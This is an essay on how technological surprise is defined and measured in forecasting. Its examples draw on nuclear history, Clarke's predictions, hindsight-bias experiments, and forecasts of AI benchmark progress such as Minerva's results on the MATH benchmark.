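# Surprise in technological forecasting and the assumption of continuity

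## What forecasters mean by a surprise

Technological forecasting is the attempt to estimate what a technology will be able to do, what it will cost or when it will arrive. Governments use these estimates to plan defences and firms use them to plan investments, but many turn out wrong. In August 1949, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, years before American intelligence had expected it to have one. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), a Hoover Institution paper, gives the test as a case of surprise about timing and counts it among the influences that drove the United States towards thermonuclear weapons. American intelligence already knew that an atomic bomb was possible, because the United States had used two in 1945, but it misjudged how fast the Soviet programme could move.

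A *forecast* is a statement about what will happen, often with a date or a probability. Forecasters usually follow a *metric*, a quantity that stands for progress, such as the cost of a solar panel per watt or the top speed of an aircraft. The *trend* is the pattern in the metric's past values. The *mechanism* is whatever produces that pattern, such as investment, manufacturing experience, or shrinking components. Judging an outcome requires a *baseline*, a projection to compare it with.

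Choosing a baseline takes judgement. The Hudson Institute, the American research organisation that Herman Kahn directed in the 1960s, gives the example of a country whose economy grew by 2 percent a year for a long time and then by 6 percent a year for the last ten. If the size of the economy today is set at 100, in ten years it would reach about 122 at the older rate and about 179 at the recent one. If it actually reaches 180, an analyst who used the older rate will report a leap, while one who used the recent rate will report nothing unusual. The choice depends on what the analyst thinks caused the faster growth, which might be a period of catching up that will end or a lasting change in the economy.

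Forecasters usually start by assuming *continuity*, meaning that a metric will go on changing at about its past rate. A *discontinuity* is a jump far beyond what extrapolating the past would give. A discontinuity isn't always a surprise. When British Airways and Air France retired Concorde in 2003, the top speed of scheduled air travel fell by more than half, but anyone who had read the airlines' announcements that spring would have expected it. Gradual change can also be surprising. A document in the CIA's public reading room describes a type of surprise that builds up over years or decades without any sudden, obvious change, and includes industrial and technological revolutions in that category.

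### Surprise as low probability

The economist Neil Kay wrote in 1984 that an event is surprising if people did not anticipate it, or if they gave it so low a probability that they "effectively discounted" it (quoted in the university course notes *Surprise*). Most people would probably say the same. The definition is also practical, because if a forecaster recorded a 1 percent chance for an event that then happened, anyone can look up that figure and use it to calculate the size of the surprise, called the surprisal.

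Events that people never anticipated are harder to handle because no one assigned them a probability. *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, uses the laser to argue that uncertainty about a technology extends well beyond its invention. People found so many uses for the laser in its first thirty years that it is hard to see how anyone could have listed them beforehand, let alone estimated the probability of each.

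The Aspen Global Change Institute's *Anticipating Global Change Surprises*, which presents the conclusions of a workshop on environmental change, distinguishes between risk, uncertainty and surprise. Risk means that people know both the possible outcomes and their probabilities, while uncertainty means that they know only the outcomes. A surprise, in the strict sense, is an outcome that nobody knew of or expected, so nobody can name one in advance. Senator Bill Bradley once asked a panel of atmospheric scientists what kind of surprises they had in mind. They replied that surprises can't be known in advance, but then admitted that they had a list, which included sudden changes in ocean currents and breakthroughs in the price of alternative energy. The workshop settled on a looser sense of the word, under which people can anticipate at least some surprises.

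A more serious problem with defining surprise as low probability is that improbable events happen all the time. Any particular set of winning lottery numbers was wildly improbable before the draw, yet nobody is surprised when it comes up. *Making Sense of Surprise* (Maguire, Maguire and Keane, 2011) describes a less artificial case from a 2003 study by the psychologists Karl Teigen and Gideon Keren. They asked people about Erik, a runner in a 5,000-metre race with two laps to go. Some read that the whole field was bunched together. Others read that Erik was second, behind a single leader, with everyone else far back. Readers gave him a 14.1 percent chance of winning from the bunch and a 37.4 percent chance from second place. Yet they rated his victory as slightly more surprising from second place, at 4.16 on a five-point scale against 3.96. The difference is small, but if surprise simply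 rose as probability fell, readers should have found his victory clearly more surprising from the bunch.

Teigen and Keren concluded that surprise depends on contrast. Erik's win from second place surprised readers because they strongly expected somebody else to win, whereas they had no particular winner in mind when the competitors were close together.

### Surprise as a gap between expectation and reality

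Ecologists define surprise relative to what people expected. In *The resilience of terrestrial ecosystems*, Holling (1986) counted as surprises cases where causes turn out to be sharply different from what people had conceived, where a system behaves in a profoundly unexpected way, or where an action has the opposite of its intended result. The Aspen workshop adopted his shorter version, "when perceived reality departs qualitatively from expectation", as its working definition.

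A forecaster who expects a battery to last 400 kilometres and sees it last 410 has made an error, but the result doesn't differ qualitatively from what she expected. *Ecological surprise* (Filbee-Dexter, Pittman and colleagues, 2017) relaxes the qualitative requirement. It draws the expected and observed behaviour of an ecosystem as two lines on a graph and treats the distance between them as the magnitude of the surprise, which makes surprise a matter of degree. The deviation must still be significant, and novelty alone isn't enough. A new species in a deep-sea haul is new knowledge, but ecologists who know those waters expect to find new species there. Robert Paine surprised ecologists in 1966 by showing that a single species could influence an ecosystem out of all proportion to its numbers, which contradicted the dominant view that many components mattered about equally.

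Langan Riekhof and Lin apply this way of thinking to technology, defining a *strategic* technological surprise as a development that significantly and unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and requires a major response. One of their cases is Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in 1957. They point out that Americans had not expected the supposedly backward Soviet Union to be first, although nobody had thought a satellite impossible. Another case is DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, which in 2025 upset an assumption in Washington that China could not produce competitive AI at scale.

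The part about planning assumptions is useful. The part about a major response concerns how important an event is, which is separate from how surprising it is. A government may respond massively to something its own experts had predicted, or do little about something that overturned what they believed. Langan Riekhof and Lin concede that whether a surprise counts as strategic is partly discretionary.

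### Surprise as something hard to explain

Maguire and colleagues proposed that an event is more surprising the harder it is to fit into what someone already understands. On this view, missing house keys are surprising until you remember leaving them in the door. They tested the idea in four experiments with students. Bayesian surprise, a related idea in mathematics, measures how far an observation changes someone's beliefs.

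The researchers first asked 84 students to rate how probable and how surprising rain would be tomorrow, given four short descriptions. They dropped 23 students who gave rain more than a 20 percent chance after reading "It rains one day a week", which implies a chance of about 14 percent. The rest gave rain practically the same chance after that sentence (15 percent) as after reading that an area of high pressure would bring clear, sunny conditions (16 percent). But they rated rain more surprising after the high-pressure forecast, at 5.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.6 after the bare frequency.

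A rainy Tuesday is consistent with the forecast "It rains one day a week", but it would contradict a forecast that explained why Tuesday would be dry. The difference seems trivial in meteorology, but it matters for technology. An analyst who believes only that battery costs drop sharply about once a decade need not change her mind when they do. If she had explained why the present chemistry cannot get cheaper, she would have to find out what was wrong with her explanation.

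The second experiment held the expectation fixed and varied the explanation. Fifty-two students read sixteen everyday stories, including one about Anna, who sets her alarm for 7 a.m. before a job interview. When the expected thing happened (the alarm rang), the average surprise rating across the stories was 1.88 out of 7. When it did not, the rating was 4.95. The rating was 4.46 when the story included a cause, such as a power cut in the night, and 5.04 when it included an irrelevant detail, such as a good night's sleep. Giving a cause reliably reduced surprise, but only by about half a point, compared with the three-point difference between expected and unexpected outcomes.

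The third experiment, with 95 students, tested whether people are less surprised when they supply the explanation themselves. A control group rated their surprise at the unexpected outcomes at 5.01. A group that first wrote down its own explanations gave 4.84, which was not reliably different. Another group read the most common of those explanations as part of the story ("The batteries in the alarm clock ran out...") and gave only 3.97. The researchers suggest that a guess leaves other possible causes open, and that surprise falls when people know which cause was at work. This is plausible, since experts can produce several theories about an unexpected result within a day.

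The last experiment directly tested Teigen and Keren's contrast idea. One hundred students rated either the surprise or the probability of outcomes in the sixteen stories, and the researchers computed contrast by subtracting the probability of the unexpected outcome from that of the expected one. Probability predicted surprise (a correlation of −0.52), but contrast did not do so reliably (0.30, p = 0.099) and added nothing once the statistical model included probability.

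Maguire and colleagues present these results as favouring sense-making over probability as an account of surprise. But the correlation of −0.52 gives Kay some support, since it means that probability accounts for about a quarter of the variation in surprise, a respectable share. The test of contrast used 32 data points, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The experiments also varied how easy an event was to explain without measuring it separately, so we can't tell how much of the remaining variation it would account for. And a student imagining Anna's alarm clock is in a somewhat different position from an analyst who has staked a budget on a forecast. The weather result is the strongest of the four, because surprise doubled while the probabilities stayed level.

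### Brooks's three kinds of event

In 1986, Harvey Brooks, an American physicist who wrote on science policy, classified surprises by what happens in the world. He distinguished unexpected discrete events, sharp breaks in long-term trends, and new information suddenly entering public awareness. Other writers describe cases that fit each type reasonably well.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania was a discrete event. The Aspen Global Change Institute uses it as an example of something improbable that policymakers and managers had hardly anticipated. Penicillin caused a break in a trend. Alexander Fleming discovered it in 1928, and its widespread use in the 1940s produced what Langan Riekhof and Lin call a dramatic shift in healthcare outcomes, on top of the gains from sanitation and other public health measures. Asbestos was a surprise because of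 new information. Industry had put the material to many uses before people understood that it caused cancer.

Only the break in a trend needs a metric. The asbestos case also shows that surprise depends heavily on the observer, because a medical researcher may know something for years before it reaches a newspaper. Brooks (1995) later returned to this problem, treating attention as scarce and its management as one of the main challenges in achieving environmentally sustainable development. The typology is a useful reminder of where to look, but deciding whether a given event was a surprise still requires knowing what somebody expected.

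### The surprise-free projection

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener defined surprise against a projection of long-term trends, without surveying anyone. Their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, and their article of the same year in Daedalus' *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), set out a framework for speculating about the next thirty-three years, starting from thirteen long-term tendencies of Western society. A reader's notes on the book, also called *The Year 2000* (2021), list several of them, including population growth, urbanisation, literacy, a growing capability for mass destruction and a rising tempo of change. In *Speculations on the Next Thirty-three Years*, a lecture from the same period, Kahn traced most of the tendencies back to the eleventh or twelfth century. Kahn and Wiener called the projection in which all of them continue "surprise-free", and then worked through a set of variations on it.

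A surprise here is any departure from the continuation of existing tendencies. Patheos' *What will life be like . . . in the year 2000?* warns that calling a projection "surprise-free" does not mean that one can rely on it. Such a projection is a baseline, in the sense defined above. The encyclopedia of world problems published by the Union of International Associations (UIA) makes the standard complaint that surprise-free forecasts leave out the external shocks, nonlinear responses and discontinuous behaviour typical of social and natural systems. It also calls these forecasts necessary, which seems fair, because nobody can tell that something new has intervened without a projection of what happens if nothing does.

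The book also had a separate list of one hundred technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely before the end of the century. Time's review of the book, *The Shape of Tomorrow*, mentions home computers, three-dimensional film and battery-run television sets for $20 among the things they found probable. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed the hundred forecasts and found that fewer than half were good and timely, compared with about 80 percent of those in computers and communication. Most of the misses on this list were innovations that failed to appear in time. Such a failure can contradict an expectation as much as an early or unexpected arrival, which is what people tend to think of as technological surprise.

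Defining surprise as a departure from trend is too broad, because it includes events that were not surprising, such as the retirement of Concorde. It is also too narrow, because it excludes cases where a trend continues after everyone with relevant knowledge had good reason to think it would stop.

### From mismatch to informed expectation

*Technology Surprise* (2026), a chapter of a National Academies report on the US Army's research programmes, defines surprise as "fundamentally a mismatch between what is expected and what is experienced". It attributes expectations largely to an organisation's norms, assumptions and experience. Holling's definition is similar but requires the mismatch to be qualitative.

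The committee also borrows a list of four types of surprise from the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The first is a major breakthrough, such as the stealth aircraft that the United States developed in secret from the 1970s to defeat Soviet radar. The second is the revelation of another party's secret advances, and the committee's example is Britain breaking the German Enigma cipher with the help of an early computing machine, the Bombe. The third is faster progress than anticipated, as with British radar in the Battle of Britain, and the 1949 bomb would also fit here. The fourth is a new use of existing means, as when Germany massed its tanks in Panzer divisions in 1940. According to the National Academies' *Futures Thinking and Forecasting Technology Surprise* (2026), Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, told the committee that surprise usually concerns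 when and how someone deploys a technology, and seldom the technology itself.

This definition makes sense for an army, because an unprepared unit suffers the consequences whether or not its expectations were reasonable. But in another case from the same chapter, the British confused German radar during the Second World War by dropping strips of metal known as chaff. The Germans already understood the principle and had tested a similar weapon, but they had cancelled their programme for fear that the British would hear of it and develop a countermeasure. The historian Michael Handel called this policy "ostrich-like". Chaff was a surprise by the National Academies' definition, because the Germans experienced it without having expected it. Yet the Germans had failed to act on what they knew. Chaff was consistent with everything a well-informed German engineer had reason to believe about radar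 and about what British engineers could work out for themselves.

A definition useful to forecasters should separate those two things. From here on, this report uses "surprise" to mean an outcome that contradicts an informed expectation about how the causes of a technology's progress work. An *informed expectation* is what people who knew the evidence of the time had reason to expect.

Much of this is already in the older definitions. Holling listed mistaken causes first. In 2008 the ecologist Daniel Doak and his co-authors, quoted by Filbee-Dexter and colleagues, described a surprise as an outcome that strongly contradicts an experienced biologist's "clear, well-informed expectations." The rain experiment gives a reason to include causes in the definition, because an improbable event shows that something in our understanding is wrong only if it conflicts with that understanding. Lottery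 numbers and Concorde therefore do not count as surprises. Innovations that experts had good reason to expect but that never came still do. The 1949 bomb also counts, provided that the American estimates rested on a sound reading of the evidence and not on a low opinion of Russians.

The definition excludes some things that people ordinarily call surprises, including anything that shocked the public but not the specialists. It also fits poorly with events about which nobody had any expectation at all. Maguire and colleagues give the example of a rock coming through the window, which people would surely call surprising even though few of them had been predicting that no rock would come. One can answer that the rock contradicted an unspoken belief about what happens to windows. That answer works for the rock but is much less convincing for the later uses of the laser, because it isn't clear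 what belief, spoken or unspoken, they contradicted. Such cases may be better described as things nobody had thought about.

A more basic objection is that surprise is only a feeling, so it makes no sense to ask whether an event was really surprising. Filbee-Dexter and colleagues call surprise "necessarily subjective" because it depends on what the observer expects. Stealth aircraft, for example, did not surprise the engineers who built them. Filbee-Dexter and colleagues also quote the sociologist Matthias Gross, for whom an event is a surprise only if the person whose beliefs it contradicts notices it.

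Expectations vary from person to person, as beliefs do, but they can still be well or badly founded, and people often argue about whether they are. Filbee-Dexter and colleagues, for example, write that given what ecologists have learned about lakes, "we should now not be surprised" if a fertilised one suddenly fills with algae. The word "should" would be out of place if surprise were only an involuntary reaction, with no expectation behind it to judge.

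According to the Aspen Global Change Institute, mistaken assumptions about extreme readings of ozone in the upper atmosphere delayed detection of the Antarctic ozone hole. Nobody felt surprised during that delay, so by Gross's criterion the surprise began only when somebody noticed the hole. By the definition used here, it began as soon as the instruments took the readings, because they contradicted what informed people expected. The second definition is more useful because it lets us say that the researchers missed something.

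The reply depends heavily on the word "informed". After the event, it is easy to decide that anyone who knew the facts would have seen it coming, or that nobody could have. The judgement therefore has to start by fixing whose expectation counts and, if possible, finding where they wrote it down beforehand. The second step is to identify what that expectation was based on, because a result that breaks a law of nature calls for a different response from one that breaks a historical trend. It makes sense to set the baseline only after these steps, normally by assuming continuity unless there was a reason at the time to expect a change, and then to measure how far the outcome fell from it. The last step is to find the assumption about causes that failed.

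## Whose expectation counts, and how to record it before the event

When the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, most people did not know that anyone was building one. Physicists who had followed the journals up to 1940 knew that such a bomb might be possible, but not that anyone had made one work. The scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed it, had watched a nuclear test explosion three weeks earlier. Whether the bomb was a surprise depends on which of these groups we mean.

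### The public, specialists and insiders

By the public standard, an event is a surprise if it contradicts what most people expected. Governments have reason to care about this because public alarm can force them to act, but public expectations largely follow what newspapers cover. The specialist standard uses the expectations of people trained in the field who have read the published evidence. The insider standard adds the private knowledge of the people doing the work.

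Although insiders know the most, using their expectations as the standard would mean that a successful secret project almost never counts as a surprise, because its own engineers saw it coming. Insiders can also be badly wrong. Goodwin and Wright point out in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* that the causes of the American subprime mortgage crisis seem obvious now but apparently did not to the finance industry beforehand. They suggest that professionals get used to viewing a problem in one way, and that politics inside organisations discourages dissent.

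Information also leaks between the groups. In May 1945, two months before the test, members of the House of Lords casually used the words "atomic bomb" in a debate on defence. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, knew all about the project and told them not to believe everything they heard. The story comes from *Profiles of the Future* (1962) by the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, which Arsov excerpts at length in *Quotes* (2025).

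For most purposes the specialist standard is best, because anyone can check it against what the specialists published. If an analyst also knows what insiders expected, it makes sense to report that separately.

An expectation counts as "informed" only if the people who held it had access to the evidence at the time and were competent to use it. Fame does not establish competence. In 1926 Professor A. W. Bickerton argued that a rocket could never reach the Moon. He calculated that a gram of matter moving fast enough to escape the Earth carries 15,180 calories, while a gram of nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive he knew of, yields less than 1,500. He reasoned that an explosive that cannot lift itself can hardly lift a payload.

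Bickerton's arithmetic is correct, but his conclusion doesn't follow. As Clarke explains, the fuel does not have to escape the Earth. A rocket burns most of it close to the ground, so low energy per gram only means the rocket needs many grams of fuel for each gram of payload. Nitroglycerine also holds less energy by weight than a mixture of kerosene and liquid oxygen, and the rocket pioneers Tsiolkovsky and Goddard had explained this years before. When the Soviet probe Lunik II hit the Moon in 1959, it contradicted Bickerton's expectation but not an informed one.

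Clarke already knew about Lunik II when he wrote, and it is easy to call someone incompetent once events have proved him wrong. The fair test is whether a contemporary could have shown the mistake using the evidence of the time. Bickerton fails this test, because anyone with Goddard's papers could have corrected him in 1926.

### Nuclear energy from 1933 to 1945

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Today in Science History quotes this wording from The Times's report the next day. In New Zealand, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) gave a stronger version, reporting that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine, as if they had ruled out every possible method.

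Rutherford's remark has become a stock example of a great scientist getting the future wrong. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) defends it as perfectly reasonable in context. Rutherford was discussing reactions that John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had produced by firing protons from their new accelerator. A proton that struck a lithium nucleus could release far more energy than it carried, but very few protons hit a nucleus, so the accelerator used much more energy than the reactions released. Every new reaction needed another proton from the accelerator. Backreaction compares the method to making antimatter at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, to fuel an engine.

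Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read the report in The Times and, by his own account, was annoyed. Within weeks he had thought of a way around the problem. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever one struck it, each reaction could set off two more, and the process could continue without an accelerator. Szilard's 1934 patent application for this chain reaction included the idea that the material would need a minimum size. He assigned the patent to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret.

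Szilard did not know which element would work. He suspected beryllium and later indium, but experiments supported neither, and in December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty that there was no longer any need to maintain the patent. That month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split roughly in half, a process Frisch named fission. Until then, nearly everyone had assumed that a neutron could at most chip small pieces off a nucleus. Early in 1939 several teams found that fission released extra neutrons, and Szilard asked the Admiralty to disregard his letter.

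Expert opinion on whether nuclear weapons were possible shifted quickly. According to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, even physicists did not generally think them possible a few years before the first ones existed. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, dates the change to about 1939.

In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees at the University of Birmingham, wrote a secret memorandum for the British government. They calculated that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would need only about a pound of it, and that a five-kilogram bomb would release as much energy as several thousand tons of dynamite. Their figure of a pound was much too low, since a bare sphere of uranium-235 needs about fifty kilograms. But they had the mechanism right, and their energy estimate was of the right order of magnitude for the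 bombs that followed.

After that, American and British physicists stopped publishing their results, but a specialist could still learn something from their silence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists were no longer publishing, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it. He got quite close to what the insiders knew without access to any secrets.

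The insiders were confident that a bomb was possible but unsure how well the first one would work. Before the July 1945 test, scientists at Los Alamos ran a betting pool on how powerful the explosion would be. Norman Ramsey chose zero and Edward Teller chose the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT. Isidor Rabi won with 18,000 tons, close to the actual figure of about 20,000.

That result was extraordinary by the standards of earlier explosives. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) reports that no one in 1940 had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and that by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as potent. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* fits an exponential curve to energy per weight of explosive from gunpowder onwards and calculates that the bomb delivered roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Fitting a straight line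 instead, or leaving the early gunpowder figure out of the exponential fit, still gives more than 3,000 years.

The people at Los Alamos could expect such a jump because they relied on nuclear physics instead of extrapolating from gunpowder. They knew that nuclear reactions release vastly more energy per kilogram than chemical ones, and they had reason to think they could start one. So the surprise came before the discontinuity. In the winter of 1938–39, specialists had to revise their ideas about what a neutron does to a nucleus, but the metric did not move until 1945. An analyst who looked only at the curve for explosives would date the surprise about six years too late.

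### Clarke's expected and unexpected inventions

Clarke sorted bad predictions into two types. A *failure of nerve* happens when a forecaster has all the relevant facts but refuses to accept what they imply. His examples include the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who declared powered flight practically impossible after the basic facts of aeronautics had been published. A *failure of imagination* happens when a forecaster reasons correctly from the available facts but does not allow for vital facts that are still undiscovered. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that we could never know what the stars are made of, and the spectroscope, which identifies chemical elements by their light, soon proved him wrong. Clarke puts Rutherford in the second group.

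The distinction is useful because it fits the requirement that expectations be informed. If the evidence already pointed towards flight, the Wright brothers did not surprise anyone who had read it properly. Comte's case is closer to a real surprise, since Clarke says no one could have imagined the spectroscope.

In practice the two types are hard to tell apart. Clarke's worst example of a failure of nerve is Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research during the Second World War. Bush told a Senate committee in December 1945 that a 3,000-mile rocket able to hit a city with an atomic bomb was impossible "for many years". Such a rocket would have had to weigh about 200 tons, and the largest then in use, the German V-2, weighed fourteen. The Soviet Union flew one in 1957. Clarke takes this as a refutation, but Bush never said how many years he meant, so the twelve that passed arguably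 fit his forecast.

Clarke also drew up lists of unexpected and expected inventions and discoveries. The unexpected ones include X-rays, nuclear energy, photography, sound recording, transistors and lasers. The expected ones include cars, flying machines, submarines, spaceships and telephones, along with death rays, telepathy and immortality. He wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had foreseen any of the unexpected ones very far in advance.

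Kevin Kelly writes in *Expected and Unexpected Inventions*, on his blog The Technium, that Clarke seems to have used no data, such as the earliest mention of each idea in old books. Clarke applied what Kelly calls a "perplex the ancient" test, which asks whether someone like Leonardo da Vinci would understand the device. He would understand a helicopter but not a nuclear reactor. Kelly made similar lists for later inventions and admitted that his choices were subjective too. He suggested that we expect an invention if we can picture it by analogy with something familiar. He thinks genetically modified crops would surprise no one, for example, because they are breeding by another means.

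This may well explain what people find easy to imagine, but imagining something is different from expecting it. Flying machines are on Clarke's expected list, yet he also reports that at the start of the twentieth century scientists were almost unanimous that heavier-than-air flight was impossible. Telepathy is on the same list, although nobody has achieved it. Nuclear energy is on the unexpected list, yet in the same book Clarke describes Rutherford making fun of people who predicted it, and H. G. Wells had put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914. By contrast, Times Higher Education's *Galactic gadgetry* (1995) recalls a series of 1920s booklets in which distinguished authors predicted, among other things, that atomic energy would prove impossible.

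Both lists also lack dates, probabilities and any indication of whose expectations they describe. They work as a reminder that some of the most important technologies depended on facts that nobody knew a generation earlier, but they are almost worthless as evidence of what informed people expected shortly before each invention.

### What hindsight does to the evidence

Clarke noticed that scientists who had called space travel impossible could very quickly start claiming they had said it was possible all along. He treated this as a failing of pessimists, but psychologists have since found something similar in people with no reputation to protect.

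The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the standard experiments in 1975, in a paper reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). He gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a final sentence stating that one of the outcomes had happened, so three of the four groups received false information. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

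Students who did not know the result gave the British a 33.8 percent chance of victory, while those told that the British had won gave them 57.2 percent. Telling students that the Gurkhas had won raised the estimate for a Gurkha victory from 21.3 to 38.4 percent. Fischhoff used four events in six versions of the experiment, which allowed 24 such comparisons. The estimate rose in all of them, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The rise for the British victory was the largest.

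Being told an outcome also changed how the students judged the evidence. In one version, they rated the relevance of each fact on a seven-point scale. The fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" scored 4.28 among students told no outcome and 5.78 among those told that the British had won. Similarly, when an investigator goes back through the files after a technological breakthrough, some reports will look like clear warnings because the investigator knows which warnings came true.

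The students may have been learning from the result, since a British victory could be evidence that the British had better chances than the passage suggested. Fischhoff accepts that an outcome can teach us something, and that there is no sure way to assign a probability to a unique war. So in a second experiment he told 80 students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher on average than those of students who had not been told. In a third, 94 students had to guess how students who did not know the outcome had answered, and knowing the result added 8.7 points to their guesses.

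People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and his colleague Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the probability of events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same students tried to recall their answers. They overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and understated those they had given to events they believed had not.

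Replications have given mixed results. FORRT's atlas of replication studies lists two failures and one success on its page *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. The success is a large study, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), in which Chen and colleagues repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found a medium-sized effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The evidence for Fischhoff is therefore probably stronger than the tally of two to one suggests. The wider literature also supports him. *Hindsight bias* (2012), a review, counts more than 800 papers on the subject, with evidence from medical diagnoses, labour disputes and terrorist attacks.

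It is less clear whether people can undo the effect. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants gave the actual outcome an average probability of 60.66 percent under hindsight instructions and 49.54 percent under foresight instructions, a gap close to Fischhoff's. But those who answered in hindsight first lowered their average from 58.85 to 49.22 percent when then asked for a foresight judgement. This suggests people can sometimes recover their earlier view, contrary to Fischhoff's second experiment. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might help.

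Hindsight makes past surprises hard for technological forecasters to recognize. Analysts who decide that the atomic bomb was always on its way will see nothing to correct in what physicists believed in 1938. Without a document from before the event, it is very hard to show that these analysts are wrong.

Old documents can help show what people expected before an event, if someone can find them. We can say with some confidence what Szilard thought in 1934 because he filed a patent, and what Frisch and Peierls thought in 1940 because they wrote a memorandum. But people tend to remember the documents that make a good story. Clarke collected statements by astronomers who were wrong about spaceflight, so we can't use his collection to work out how many were right.

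### What a forecaster should write down

The writer Dan Davies proposes a law: "If you don't make predictions, you'll never know what to be surprised by". He also suggests using it in reverse, by asking after a surprising event whether you might have predicted it. The law is good advice, but using it in reverse invites hindsight bias unless you have a written record of what you expected before the event.

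A useful record has six parts: the metric, the date, a probability distribution, the inputs that the forecaster assumes, the causal reasons, and what would count against them. Rutherford left nothing of this kind, but a record of his 1933 claim might have looked like this, with invented numbers:

- Metric: energy released by breaking up atoms, divided by the energy that the apparatus consumes.
- Date: the end of 1943.
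- Probability distribution: a 90 percent chance that the best ratio is below one in a million, and a 1 percent chance that it is above one.
- Assumed inputs: university budgets of the present size, and no military programme.
- Causal reasons: very few protons hit a nucleus, and each reaction needs a new proton.
- What would count against them: a reaction whose products set off further reactions.

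From the last line, Rutherford's successors would have known to reconsider the forecast in early 1939, when experiments found the spare neutrons, almost four years before Enrico Fermi's team started the first controlled chain reaction in Chicago. They would also have known exactly which part of the forecast had gone wrong. Rutherford's point about proton beams remained sound.

Whether a technology appears to have jumped can depend on the metric, so someone who chooses the metric after the event can get either answer. Energy per weight of explosive rose sharply in 1945 with the first nuclear weapons. But AI Impacts estimates that each additional early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 money, against roughly $10,500 for a ton of TNT. These figures are rough and leave out the cost of the rest of a conventional bomb, but it isn't clear that there was any progress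 on cost.

Bush left out the date. The need for a full distribution is less obvious, since most forecasters prefer to give a single number. Goodwin and Wright treat every forecast as a probability distribution, even when the forecaster reports only the middle of it, and they use forecasts of product demand to show why its width matters. If two managers both expect to sell 2,500 units, one with a standard deviation of 250 and the other of 500, they should react differently to sales of 3,250. Under a normal distribution, the chance of sales at least that high was about 1 in 700 for the first manager and about 1 in 15 for the second, who should hardly be surprised. If both had recorded only "2,500", they would appear equally wrong.

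Others can also use probabilities to check the forecaster over time. If it rains on about 10 percent of the days to which a forecaster gave a 10 percent chance, she is well calibrated. Goodwin and Wright admit that this check mostly fails for rare events, because there are too few of them. For those events, people have to rely more on the forecaster's written reasons.

Assumed inputs matter because a forecast can fail for reasons that have little to do with technology. According to AI Impacts, the Manhattan Project cost about $26 billion in 2014 dollars, and about 90 percent of it went to building factories and producing the nuclear material. Clarke thought that without the war, atomic energy might have taken most of a century. A physicist who predicted in 1939 that no one would have a bomb by 1945 could have understood the physics perfectly but not imagined that a government would spend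 so much.

Forecasters should also record why they believe their forecast, even though their reasons may be wrong. Goodwin and Wright warn that a causal theory can fit the data and have wide expert support but still be false. Writing the reasons down at least prevents the forecaster from replacing them with better ones later.

No list of reasons will include a cause that nobody has thought of, but a forecast about a broad metric can still reveal the surprise. A chemist in 1935 could have given a 99 percent chance that no explosive would exceed five times the energy of TNT by 1950. The atomic bomb would have proved her wrong even if she had known nothing about uranium. It is harder to say which metric would have revealed the later uses of the laser.

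### Recorded forecasts of AI progress

Artificial intelligence provides good examples because researchers test AI systems on published sets of problems, called *benchmarks*, and forecasters can predict the scores. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, organised a forecasting contest on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from secondary-school mathematics competitions. The best system at the time scored 6.9 percent on it, and the forecasters' median prediction for 30 June 2022 was 12.7 percent. They did not expect a score of about 50 percent until 2025, and Steinhardt found even that surprisingly fast.

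At the end of June 2022, Google published results for its language model Minerva, which scored 50.3 percent. The forecasters had recorded a metric, a date and a distribution, and the result was far above the range they had thought likely. Because of this record, nobody could claim afterwards that they had expected the result or that the target had been vague.

The definition of the forecast's metric was vague in one respect, however. Google reached 50.3 percent by having Minerva answer each problem dozens of times and taking the most common answer. With one attempt per problem, Minerva scored 33.6 percent. That is still more than two and a half times the forecast of 12.7 percent, but nearly half of the gap between the forecast and 50.3 percent came from the repeated attempts, which a stricter definition might have excluded.

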